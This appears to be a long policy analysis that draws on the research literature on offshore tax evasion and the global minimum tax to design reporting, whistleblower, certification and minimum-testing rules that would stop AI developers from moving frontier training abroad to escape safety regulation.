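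To find out about such help, the regulator needs internal messages, sales targets and records of meetings. Binance lost some of its credit for cooperating because it was slow to produce evidence, including recordings of executives discussing American legal requirements. A developer secretly keeping its best customers in C would have the same reason to delay, so the regulator also needs evidence from people who don't work for the developer.

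## Reports from banks, tax advisers and cloud providers

Tax authorities also needed outside evidence, because people with money abroad seldom reported it voluntarily. At home, employers report wages and banks report interest, so the authorities can detect when someone leaves either off a tax return. This is third-party reporting, a duty on a bank, adviser or cloud provider to tell the authorities about its customers. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from Denmark and the United States that people seldom under-report income when somebody else reports it too. Firms have good reason to report truthfully, since the authorities can audit and fine them.

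For a long time, banks' automatic reporting did not cross borders. A French bank automatically reported a French saver's interest to the French tax authority, but a Swiss bank didn't, so France had to rely on the saver to declare it. Before the reforms of the 2010s, owners failed to declare more than 90 per cent of offshore wealth, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026).

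### Asking about one taxpayer at a time

Governments first tried treaties that let one tax authority ask another about a particular person. France, for example, needed a well-documented suspicion before it could ask, and it couldn't request a list of everyone in France with a Swiss account. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties. In 2008 one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

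In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 such treaties. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, almost a third of them with each other. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, studied how savers responded. They obtained confidential quarterly figures on bank deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositor's country. They measured how deposits changed after a treaty between two countries, such as France and Switzerland, and compared this with the change for pairs of countries that had no treaty.

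A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 per cent. Some of the deposits belonged to companies, which the treaties didn't threaten. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, theirs fell by about 22 per cent.

Owners didn't bring most of that money back to their home countries. Each treaty France signed with a haven raised French deposits by about 1.2 per cent in havens that had no treaty with France, but had no such effect in havens that did. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the international standard and its deposits grew by 60 per cent, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15 per cent.

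In one French case, somebody secretly taped a wealth manager discussing a client's two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million. France and Switzerland had just agreed to exchange information, so the manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France.

The deposit figures can miss an account's real owner because they are based on the name on the account. A French saver who deposits money through a Panamanian shell company counts as Panamanian. Almost a quarter of the deposits in havens belonged, on paper, to residents of other havens.

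### FATCA and the 30 per cent threat

Congress took a different approach in the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, which puts the duty on the foreign bank:

1. The bank searches its accounts for signs of an American owner, such as an American birthplace or address.
2. It asks those customers for their American tax numbers, and asks certain foreign companies whether Americans own them.
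3. Every year it reports the accounts to the American tax authority, either directly or through its own government.
4. If it refuses, anyone who pays it certain kinds of American income, such as dividends, must hold back 30 per cent.

Suppose a bank in B collects $100 million a year in American interest and dividends, and earns $2 million from its American customers. Refusing to report those customers would cost it $30 million a year, so it would do better to report them even if they all left. The United States doesn't have to find or prosecute anybody in B. The threat works because nearly every large bank wants to own American investments.

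The International Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals* summarises a study of FATCA's effect by De Simone, Lester and Markle. An American tax evader can send money to a company in a haven, which then buys American shares as if it were a foreign investor. If FATCA deterred this, investment from havens into American shares should have fallen relative to investment from elsewhere. It fell by 21 per cent between 2012 and 2015, or roughly $8 billion to $15 billion. Counting investments worldwide, the researchers estimate that $57 billion to $78 billion left financial accounts in havens.

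Some of the money seems to have gone into assets that banks don't report. House prices rose faster in countries that let foreigners buy freely than in countries that restricted them. Art imports rose in Geneva, which has one of the world's largest tax-free warehouses, relative to Swiss cantons without one. More than six times as many people gave up American citizenship in 2015 as in 2006, though many of them may have been honest taxpayers living abroad who were tired of the paperwork. This evidence is all indirect, because the data don't identify individual tax evaders.

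### The Common Reporting Standard

The OECD turned the American idea into a mutual arrangement in 2014. Under its Common Reporting Standard, a bank in B finds out where its foreign customers are resident for tax. Each year it reports their balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to B's tax authority, which passes the information on to the customers' own countries. If the customer is a passive company, one that mostly holds investments, the bank must also identify the people who control it. It doesn't have to do this for an active company, which earns most of its income from ordinary business. Exchanges began in 2017, and 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

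*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage 2020) estimates that the standard reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.5 per cent. It compares deposits in havens with deposits in other countries from late 2014 to late 2017, before and after each country passed its reporting law. The working paper, which estimated 11.9 per cent, put the fall at $46 billion for savers from the EU and the OECD. The fall is close to the effect of the 2009 treaties, but it doesn't show whether savers became honest or moved their money elsewhere.

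The Danish study by Boas and colleagues can, because they saw every report that foreign banks sent to Denmark for 2016 to 2019 and matched them to tax returns, wealth records and bank transfers. They estimate how much wealth Danes would have hidden abroad without the standard, and what happened to it:

- Owners brought about 40 per cent of it home.
- They began declaring another 20 per cent.
- They still didn't declare about 10 per cent, but the reports now let the tax authority find it in an audit.

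Together these closed about 70 per cent of Denmark's offshore tax gap. The study mainly covers accounts that people hold in their own names, which make up about half of offshore household wealth, and Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority.

*Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) uses Norwegian tax records and data on every bank transfer abroad to test whether people who become rich still start hiding money. Before 2013, when governments committed themselves to automatic exchange, a household that rose from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top 0.1 per cent became about 30 times as likely to send a large sum to a haven. After that, it became about three times as likely. Households that sent large sums in the earlier period also paid about 7 per cent less tax at home from then on. In the later period,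 the drop was about 1 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Rich Norwegians set up more holding companies after 2013, but they didn't send more money to havens through them. The study includes the United States in neither its list of havens nor its comparison group of ordinary countries, though, so money sent there would not show up in these results.

The EU Tax Observatory (2023) estimated that 27 per cent of the world's offshore financial wealth went untaxed in 2022, equal to 3.2 per cent of world GDP. This is the middle of three scenarios that rely on the Danish results, and later work suggests that other countries have done less well than Denmark. Parrinello reports that banks in havens disclose about 40 per cent less wealth than they hold according to independent estimates. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026)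 finds that, in the countries with the most detailed data, the reports cover between 38 and 93 per cent of offshore wealth.

Offshore wealth has stayed at around 7 per cent of household financial wealth since 2001, according to *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026). However, tax authorities can now see more of it. Country A should likewise judge an AI reporting rule by how many foreign training runs it reveals, rather than by how many data centres move back.

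### What made the difference

Wider coverage explains much of the contrast with 2009. Each haven then had to sign only 12 treaties, so savers could always find one that had no treaty with their home country. By 2018 nearly all the large havens were reporting, so savers had few other places to move their money.

Reports are much less useful when they name a company rather than a person. In a sample of 16 countries that Parrinello describes, companies and other entities held only 3 per cent of the reported accounts but 48 per cent of the money. Tax authorities that shared figures could match 82 to 96 per cent of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but the Danish and British authorities could find the owners of only 60 per cent of the passive entities.

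Some customers can also arrange for a firm they control to do the reporting. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied account data leaked from a bank on the Isle of Man. The bank didn't have to report 81 per cent of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there because, under the standard, that duty fell to investment funds, trust companies and other small firms. In some cases, the customers controlled the firm that was supposed to report on them.

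Whoever has to report also needs a reason to do it properly. Under FATCA, the bank itself faces a penalty if it fails to report, but the Common Reporting Standard leaves enforcement to the bank's own government, which gains no tax from being strict. A 2023 study by Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage found that the standard increased the money people brought home by up to 73 per cent where the haven enforced it strongly, and had no effect where enforcement was weak. Even in the Danish data, foreign banks sent no report in almost 30 per cent of the cases where a transfer showed that a Dane had an account with them.

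### The United States outside the standard

The United States, the world's largest financial centre, never joined the Common Reporting Standard. It receives reports from foreign banks under FATCA but sends much less information back. Some countries have no agreement that entitles them to any. Those that do still don't learn who owns an account held in a company's name, because American banks don't have to report that.

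Godar and Vergara estimate that Latin Americans keep 44 per cent of their offshore wealth in the United States. Some form of automatic exchange formally covers 76 per cent of the region's offshore wealth, but the share covered falls to 44 per cent if American accounts are secret in practice.

Casi and colleagues found that deposits in the United States from EU and OECD residents rose by 10.9 per cent, or about $60 billion, relative to deposits in other non-havens after the standard took effect. This looks like displacement, but the evidence is weaker than their result for havens because it depends on a single country. American interest rates began rising in December 2015, which could have attracted some of the money. The increase is also larger than the $46 billion that left the havens, so some of it must have come from elsewhere.

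The United States can refuse to reciprocate because other countries need access to its markets more than it needs their information. It could do the same with AI. American companies run the largest cloud businesses and design most of the best chips, so an agreement to report large customers would have a major gap without the United States. Few providers anywhere could ignore an agreement that included it.

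### Reports by multinationals and their advisers

Bank reports help little against profit shifting, because a multinational usually declares its subsidiaries openly. The OECD's project against profit shifting therefore introduced country-by-country reports. A group with at least €750 million of annual revenue lists its revenue, profit, tax, employees and physical assets in every country where it operates. The parent files the report at home, and its tax authority shares it with tax authorities in the other countries. They can then spot a subsidiary with €500 million of profit and three employees and investigate it, though the report alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

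Bloomberg Law's *EU Tax Data Exchange Regime Nets €6.8 Billion in Revenues* (2025) reports the European Commission's estimate that these reports brought in €5.6 billion a year. That leaves €1.2 billion for the rest of the EU's information-exchange rules. The Commission was evaluating its own policy, and it is hard to know what companies would have paid without the reports.

Some countries also make advisers disclose the schemes they sell. Britain introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules in 2004. A promoter who designs or markets a scheme must explain it to the tax authority if it has certain hallmarks, such as a demand for confidentiality or a fee that depends on the tax saved. The authority issues a reference number, which the promoter gives to clients to put on their tax returns. The authority then knows how the scheme works and who is using it, often before any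 dispute begins. This gives the government a chance to close the loophole early, though disclosure doesn't make the scheme illegal.

In 2018 the EU adopted a similar rule, DAC6, for cross-border arrangements. BDO's *EU Proposes Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation (DAC)* explains that DAC6 applies to tax advisers, banks and lawyers, and in some cases to the taxpayer. Britain replaced its own version in 2023 with a narrower rule aimed at people who help others escape the Common Reporting Standard. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), anyone who designs, markets or advises on a structure that could get around the standard or hide an offshore entity's real owner may have to report it.

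The best evidence on DAC6 again comes from bank deposits. *So close and yet so far*, a working paper, finds that foreign deposits fell in EU countries with large fines for misreporting, and that money moved to countries where advisers had few duties to report. Deposits belonging to residents of countries that sell citizenship or residence rose by $14 billion, which suggests that some people bought one or the other to avoid disclosure. Penalties remain a weakness, and the Commission's 2025 evaluation called for better penalty regimes, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Commission proposed a simplified directive in June 2026, but every member state has to agree to it (Alvarez & Marsal, *EU DAC Recast Proposal*, 2026).

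### What a cloud provider knows

A company that rents out chips is in much the same position as a bank. It knows who pays, how many chips the customer has, where they are and for how long. It can use its own invoices to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips perform 10^19, and they reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

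Ansari discusses two proposals that build on this. Egan and Heim want the United States to make compute providers identify customers who use their services for advanced AI, just as money-laundering law makes banks identify their customers. Heim and colleagues would have providers keep models and equipment secure, keep records, verify what customers tell the regulator, and cut off customers who break the rules.

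In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind. It would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify who their foreign customers were and who owned them, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the department had finalised the rule. The identification duty came from an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove its legal basis. The November 2026 US rule on renting advanced chips abroad now also requires some due diligence.

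The 2024 proposal would have done little about the A-B-C company because it was aimed at foreigners who misuse American computers. If A is the United States and the parent rents chips in its own name, the customer isn't foreign. If the subsidiary rents from a local company in B that doesn't resell an American service, the provider isn't covered. The proposal would have worked only if the subsidiary rented from an American provider or its reseller.

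Country A needs a reporting rule based on who the customer's parent is, just as FATCA is based on whether an account holder is an American taxpayer. Any provider that rents more than a certain amount of compute to a group whose parent or main AI staff are in A would report the customer, the ultimate parent, the number of chips, the hours and the location. The provider would have to trace ownership through subsidiaries to find the parent, and the regulator would add up reports from different providers. Otherwise a company could rent 2,500 chips from each of four providers and stay below a threshold of 3,000.

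### What a cloud provider can't see

The provider can count a customer's chips but usually doesn't know what the customer is using them for. A customer with 10,000 chips might be training a frontier model, serving an old one or forecasting the weather. Power use and network traffic give some clues, since chips that train one model together constantly exchange data, but a customer can disguise these patterns. A provider that hands over whole servers and lets the customer install the software sees even less. Providers also can't tell whether a model is dangerous or whether its developer has tested it properly.

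Bank reports have the same limitation. A bank knows that a customer earned interest but not whether the customer declared it, so the tax authority compares the report with the tax return. Similarly, if a provider in B reports 116 days of rental and the parent has not told A about a large training run, A can ask the parent to explain. The parent might show that it was serving customers, but it would have to produce records, and a false answer would be evasion rather than avoidance.

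This comparison works much better for training than for inference or testing. A dangerous-capability test may use so little compute that it stays below any sensible threshold, and a company can run a small open-weight model on its own machines. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models have made control through large providers partly obsolete. This seems right for using existing models, but not for training new frontier models.

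### When the developer owns the data centre

The A-B-C company's subsidiary owns its data centre, so it has no cloud provider to report on it. If A's rule applies to "providers", the subsidiary might register as one and report on its parent, like the Isle of Man firms that reported on the customers who owned them. Similar conflicts of interest exist outside B. Google is both a frontier developer and a cloud provider, and Microsoft and Amazon have less reason to report the developers that rent from them because they have invested billions of dollars in those developers.

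A can look for other outsiders, such as the chip seller, which knows how many chips it delivered and to whom, and the electricity company, which knows how much power the site uses. Neither can follow a training run from day to day, and chips can move after delivery, but their combined information makes it hard to hide a cluster of 36,000 chips. The reporter should be independent of the developer. Where nobody independent exists, A should require an outside auditor to count the chips and confirm the figures.

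As in country-by-country tax reporting, the parent could also file a confidential annual table listing, for each country, the chips the group owns or rents, its largest training runs, its unreleased frontier models, its dangerous-capability tests and its technical staff. Suppose the table shows 1,500 engineers and 1,000 chips in A, and 20 technicians and 36,000 chips in B. That would be strong evidence that people in A direct the work in B, which A needs to show under a look-through rule. The parent writes this table itself, so A should check it against reports from chip sellers and cloud providers.

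### Making a foreign provider report

A provider in B has no reason to obey A unless disobedience costs it something. A could copy FATCA and make all customers in A withhold 30 per cent of their payments to any provider that refuses to report. A provider that earns $400 million a year from those customers would lose $120 million, so it would rather report the A-B-C company, even at the risk of losing a $50 million contract.

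If the provider has no customers in A, A has no payments to withhold, because the subsidiary in B pays from its own account and the money never passes through A. Few countries have the kind of market that made FATCA work, so A would do better to act with other large customer countries, or with the countries that supply the chips, since a provider can replace one customer more easily than its only source of advanced processors.

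Savers moved their money from havens that signed treaties to havens that didn't, and developers could similarly move their training if only a few countries required cloud providers to report. But developers have fewer places to go, because few countries have enough chips. Reporting rules in perhaps a dozen countries might therefore cover most frontier training, although it would take more than a hundred countries to cover offshore bank accounts.

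### A duty on lawyers and consultants

A developer that moves its training to avoid a safety rule will probably take advice first. Country A could require lawyers, accountants, consultants and data centre brokers to disclose an arrangement within 30 days of proposing it if it has one of these hallmarks:

- It moves frontier training, testing or model weights to a country without an equivalent safety duty, while the people who direct the work stay in A.
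- It divides a training run or its spending between companies so that each stays below a threshold.
- It keeps test results or safety staff in a separate company so that the parent doesn't learn of them.
- It hides the ultimate parent from a provider that has to report.

The regulator would give the arrangement a reference number, and the developer would quote that number in its safety filings. As in tax, disclosure would not mean that the arrangement was unlawful. A company moving for cheap electricity could disclose the plan, explain the reason and go ahead with the move.

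This duty would probably do less for AI than DOTAS does for tax. A tax promoter may sell one scheme to hundreds of clients, so a single disclosure exposes all of them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, each has its own lawyers, and each will use schemes designed for it alone. If a company designs its own scheme, no outside adviser can report it, so the duty should fall on the company. This is self-reporting again, but with a penalty for failing to report and a specific question that executives have to answer.

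Lawyers will object that they must keep their clients' secrets. The EU's highest court partly agreed in December 2022, when it struck down a part of DAC6 that required lawyers bound by secrecy to notify other advisers that those advisers had a duty to report. The simplest answer is to exempt the lawyer from reporting and require the client to report instead. The lawyer would have to tell the client about this duty, so the client couldn't later plead ignorance. Consultants and brokers have no similar claim to secrecy, and a large move abroad usually needs some of them.

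### Privacy and cost

Customer reports would show a government who is using computers and how much, which could reveal a company's research plans or help the government watch its critics. FATCA has raised this problem for years, and ECMI's *Tackling Offshore Tax Evasion and Avoidance* argues that FATCA makes EU countries breach their own data protection law. But the reports described here would contain no prompts, training data or code, and a high threshold would exclude individuals and small firms. A should also forbid other uses of the reports and make leaking them a crime, because a rival would pay well to know when a competitor's next training run will finish.

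The cost of checking customers depends mostly on the size threshold. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers and a basic identity check costs $50. Checking all of them would cost $5 million. If only 20 rent enough chips to train a frontier model, the provider could spend $10,000 investigating each one and its owners, for a total of $200,000. The American proposal of 2024 would have required identity checks on foreign customers of any size, so most of its cost would have fallen on customers who could never have trained such a model.

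A high threshold makes it easier to escape by splitting the work, so the regulator has to combine reports by ultimate parent. Someone would also have to read the reports. Boas and colleagues found that errors in foreign banks' reports, and differences in tax rates between countries, kept Denmark from correcting tax returns automatically. An AI regulator would receive a few dozen reports a year instead of hundreds of thousands, so its staff could follow up each mismatch.

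### Whistleblowers and leaks

Insiders know things that the providers can't see. According to Casi and colleagues, whistleblowing and leaked bank data helped persuade the United States to pass FATCA. The best-known source was Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS in Switzerland, who told the American authorities how the bank helped its clients hide money. Birkenfeld went to prison for his part in the scheme, and in 2012 the American tax authority awarded him $104 million.

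Leaks don't replace regular reports. After the Pandora Papers exposed the owners of many offshore companies in 2021, Britain's tax authority sent 1,277 letters to people it had identified. By March 2025 it had received 220 replies and 22 disclosures of undeclared income, according to TaxWatch's *Broken offshore promises undermine the UK’s tax system*. Many of the recipients may have owed nothing, but leaked information also soon goes out of date.

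Employees are also the main independent source of information about AI models that a company uses only internally, but contracts can stop them from speaking. In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company, after reports that they could have lost their shares for criticising it. Country A should make any contract void to the extent that it stops someone from reporting a safety violation to the regulator, and should accept reports from a subsidiary's staff and contractors abroad.

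The United States pays tax whistleblowers a share of the money it recovers, but exposing a hidden safety test recovers no unpaid tax. Instead, A could pay rewards out of fines. An engineer who gives up a well-paid job may need a large reward, and an engineer in B might also need a visa, because B could treat the disclosure as a crime.

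## Minimum standards and pressure on permissive countries

A whistleblower in a permissive country may expose one company, but the country can keep its lax rules and offer them to other companies. Governments faced the same problem with tax havens. In October 2021, more than 135 countries and territories joined a deal meant to make countries benefit less from offering low tax rates. Its second part, Pillar Two, is a global minimum tax that began to apply in 2024.

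### How the global minimum tax works

The tax covers multinational groups that had revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. The OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) estimates that groups above this threshold control about 90 per cent of corporate revenue. Each group adjusts the accounts it already prepares for its shareholders and works out, for each country, what share of its profit there it pays in tax. Wherever that share is below 15 per cent, the group owes a top-up tax. Because it does this separately for each country, it can't offset low taxes in a haven against high taxes elsewhere, as the American tax of 2017 allowed.

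The group can exempt profit equal to a percentage of its payroll and physical assets in the country. The theory is that profit from a factory is less likely than profit from a patent to have been shifted there from another country.

Suppose the A-B-C company's subsidiary earns 100 in B and pays 5 in tax there, and its staff and equipment exempt 20 of the income. Its tax rate is 5 per cent, so:

top-up = (15% − 5%) × (100 − 20) = 8

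The group pays 13 in total. That is less than 15 because the exempt 20 bears only B's own tax.

Countries may collect the 8 in a fixed order:

1. B, the source country, can collect it through a domestic top-up tax that follows the agreed formula.
2. If B doesn't, A can collect it from the ultimate parent. If A hasn't adopted the rule, the right passes to the country of the next company down the ownership chain.
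3. If none of those countries collects it, other countries that have adopted the rules and have part of the group on their soil divide it among themselves, in proportion to the group's employees and physical assets there. They can do this by refusing the local company some of its usual deductions.

If C had three-quarters of the employees and assets counted in the last step, it would collect 6 of the 8. Collecting from the parent resembles a controlled foreign company rule. The last step is more unusual because it lets C tax profits that a sister company earned in B.

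B's best response is to collect the tax itself. The company pays 13 whether the 8 goes to A or to B, so B can take the money without becoming less attractive. But B has to copy the formula, because if it raised its ordinary tax rate to 15 per cent instead, the company would pay 15 and might leave.

Normally, a tax haven that raises its rate loses business to havens that don't. Under the minimum tax, a haven that keeps its rate low for large multinational groups mostly gives up revenue that other governments then collect. No country has to adopt the tax, but those in the agreement have accepted that others may apply it. The tax can therefore work without every haven's consent if enough of the countries where parent companies are based take part.

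### What the tax has raised

Thomas reports for Reuters that more than 60 countries and territories had implemented the rules by July 2026. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026), a critical article from the libertarian Cato Institute, counts about 55. China, India and the United States have not implemented the rules. Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* finds that adopters most favor domestic top-up taxes, as B's incentives would suggest.

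The best evidence so far comes from an OECD working paper, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, which compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. Michel reports that the tax increased effective rates by an estimated 1.7 percentage points. The OECD found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment, and estimates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue.

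That comparison is convincing for groups near the threshold, but a technology giant with a hundred times as much revenue may respond differently, and the revenue estimate has to include such giants. One year is also too short to see much change in investment. Michel instead applies other researchers' estimates to the higher tax rate to predict that investment will fall by about 8 per cent.

The revenue is lower than governments had hoped. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory estimated that a 15 per cent minimum could have raised about $270 billion that year, but that loopholes would halve this to $136 billion (Fortune, 2023). The OECD's estimate for 2024 is equivalent to $90 billion to $124 billion, which is below even the halved figure.

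The OECD (2026) has also modelled the tax's longer-term effects. It expects corporate tax revenue to be 3.2 to 5.4 per cent higher, and profit shifting 22.6 to 44.6 per cent lower, than if no country had adopted the tax. It expects effective tax rates in investment hubs to rise by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points. These are predictions by the organisation that designed the tax, and the range for profit shifting is wide. They can't yet be checked against the figures by Gidron and colleagues, which end in 2023.

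Michel argues that the whole agreement was unnecessary. Tax rates rose most for groups whose own countries had adopted the parent-country rule, which a government could have passed alone. This suggests that country A needn't wait for a treaty before regulating its own developers. But it doesn't show that many countries would have acted alone, since doing so would have given their companies a reason to move their headquarters.

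### Giving the tax back

B can also collect the tax and then return it. As KPMG (2026) explains, grants and certain refundable credits do little to lower the measured tax rate, because they generally count as extra income. Suppose B taxes the subsidiary's income of 100 at 15 per cent, then pays the subsidiary a grant of 10. The subsidiary has paid 15 on an income of 110, a rate of 13.6 per cent. Ignoring exemptions, the group owes a top-up of 1.5 and keeps 8.5 of the grant. If the rules treated the grant as a tax cut, the rate would be 5 per cent and the top-up of 10 would cancel the grant.

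Since January 2026 countries have had more room to offer tax incentives. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes a new exemption for incentives tied to spending or production. The exemption is capped at 5.5 per cent of a corporate group's local payroll or of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets, whichever is higher, with an alternative cap based on the assets' value. Bloomberg Tax's *Incentives Flexibility to Help Countries Adopt Global Tax Deal* (2026) quotes a senior OECD official as saying that countries could now offer "more generous" incentives.

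Data centres could benefit substantially from this. A $2.5 billion cluster that loses its value evenly over five years depreciates by $500 million a year, so B could give its owner up to $27.5 million a year in qualifying incentives without triggering a top-up tax.

A safety rule is harder to undo with a refund than a tax is. If B pays for a developer's tests, the developer still runs them, and the public is as safe as if the developer had paid. B would have to grade the tests leniently to undo their effect.

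### The exemption for American groups

In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. A year later, the 147 countries and territories in the OECD's tax forum agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement. It exempts groups with an American ultimate parent from both the parent-country rule and the last-resort rule for financial years starting in 2026 or later.

The text lets any country apply for an exemption if its tax system meets certain conditions, and doesn't exempt the United States by name. According to Wolters Kluwer, the conditions include a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a minimum tax on large companies, a broad tax on foreign profits, and no material risk that the country's large groups will pay less than 15 per cent at home or abroad. So far only the United States has qualified. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns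 for financial transparency, notes that the conditions are close to existing American policy and doubts that the United States meets them all. The American minimum tax on foreign profits is 12.6 per cent, according to Dawn (2026).

Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. If the A-B-C company's parent were American, B could still collect its 8. But if B didn't, no other country could collect it under Pillar Two, and the group would owe only the tax due under American law. B therefore has less reason to collect the top-up tax from American groups, and might attract some by not collecting it.

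TaxWatch's *A blank cheque?* gives a "ball-park estimate" that the exemption could spare American multinationals $40.5 billion a year in top-up taxes by 2026. The actual loss will depend partly on how many countries collect the tax themselves. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) concludes that the minimum tax has survived but that the United States has gained a competitive advantage. The members have promised to review the effects by 2029.

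### Blacklists

The minimum tax makes a haven's low rate less useful, while a blacklist puts pressure on the country directly. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up, issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and sends assessors to check how well each country follows them. Countries with weak controls go on a "grey" list or, in the worst cases, a "black" one. Foreign banks may then check customers from a listed country more carefully or refuse to deal with them, which also hurts honest businesses there.

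*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. It also cautions that money laundering is hard to measure, so the figures don't establish that it has fallen. A government can pass the recommended laws and then neglect to enforce them, so the task force also assesses countries against 11 outcomes.

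The G20's 2009 threat of sanctions against tax havens had a similar weakness. Havens quickly signed treaties in response, but many signed them with each other, so the number of signatures was a poor measure of cooperation.

Powerful countries also tend to escape this pressure. The EU publishes a list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, but considers only countries outside the EU. Belgium and the Netherlands therefore can't appear on it, although Tørsløv and colleagues count both as havens. The United States has stayed outside the Common Reporting Standard without facing the sort of sanctions small havens faced in 2009.

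An AI blacklist would have the same problem, but worse. A country with enough chips for frontier training would probably be harder to punish safely than a small island. If A's allies listed B, they would also hurt a hospital there that uses the same data centres as the A-B-C company. And B could probably get off the list by passing a testing law, even if its regulator had only two employees. Any list should therefore depend on what B's regulator has done, such as how many models it has tested and whether it has ever delayed one.

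### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that adopt and enforce them, rather than blacklist those that don't. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

To be certified, B might have to license the training of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10^24 operations for models and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres, but only as examples. The figure for models is now low, at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A licensed data centre couldn't serve an unlicensed developer and would have to report frontier training. The A-B-C company's subsidiary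 would need a licence for its data centre even though it owns the building and has no outside customers.

The organisation would certify countries rather than companies, so B's own regulator would inspect the companies. The advantage is that fewer foreigners would see how a developer trains its models. If international inspectors examined the most advanced companies directly, they might spread dangerous techniques or pass secrets to a rival government.

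Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept selling chips to B would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that such an agreement would be harder to start and might collapse if a major market left. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, which summarises the plan, suggests that a few major countries could start the agreement and let others join.

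This approach is modeled partly on civil aviation. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well countries oversee their airlines. If American officials decide that a country falls short of ICAO standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also became far better over those 75 years, so the audits can't explain all of the decline. Aviation rules are also easier to enforce, because officials can stop an airliner when it lands, while an AI model's answer can cross a border without any official noticing.

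The import ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. AI now helps write so much software that a ban on everything made with its help might cover most modern goods, and customs officers can't tell which model helped design a product. A ban on selling access to the models themselves would be easier to enforce. The limits on chips are more promising because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones.

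Trager and colleagues argue that such restrictions would probably be legal under world trade law, which allows exceptions for safety and security. But a trade panel may ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. A ban on all of B's AI would be harder to defend if A could have required the missing safety tests instead.

### A top-up safety duty

No country has adopted a safety duty modelled on the minimum tax. The design below is an inference from how the tax works.

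A and C agree on a minimum set of tests for every frontier model. The company gets credit for any equivalent tests it has already done in B, and A requires the parent to do the rest. If A fails to act, C requires them before the company may sell the model there. As a formula:

top-up = agreed minimum − equivalent tests already done

Suppose the agreed minimum has ten tests. B requires four of them, but lets the company do one with questions that its engineers have already seen. A accepts only the other three, so the company must still do seven.

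A safety rule modeled on the tax should leave out the exemption for staff and equipment, because real activity in B doesn't make a model safer. It also shouldn't let companies comply after the year ends, as they can with a tax bill, because they have to finish safety tests before they release a model or start relying on it internally.

The duty works by reducing what the company saves by moving. In the worked example of when moving pays, escaping A's rules saved the company $120 million, while relocation and lost customers cost it $70 million. These figures leave out the expected penalty, since avoidance may be lawful. If the top-up makes the company run all the tests and wait for their results, the company saves nothing by moving and loses $70 million.

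The agreed minimum can be less strict than A's rules. If it removes more than $50 million of the $120 million saving, moving costs more than it saves and the company stays. If the company already owns a data centre in B, moving costs only $30 million, so the minimum has to remove more than $90 million of the saving. A modest minimum would therefore deter companies that would have to build in B, but not those that already have data centres there.

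If the A-B-C company trains a model in B and sells it in C, A can make the parent do the seven missing tests. Engineers in A can run many of them over the internet. If B forbids the subsidiary to give them access, the tests remain undone and C blocks the sale. If the group uses a model only in B, C has no sale to block, so enforcement depends on A's power over the parent. If the parent has also moved to B, C can still protect its own market but can't easily apply its rules to the internal model. If the group has neither a parent nor customers in a participating country, nobody can enforce the top-up.

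If many customer countries take part, the company could face the same test twenty times. The tax avoids such duplication by fixing who collects and how much. Countries could avoid it in safety testing by assigning each test to the country best able to judge the results. C might test for biological risks and another country for cyberattack risks, with each accepting the other's results.

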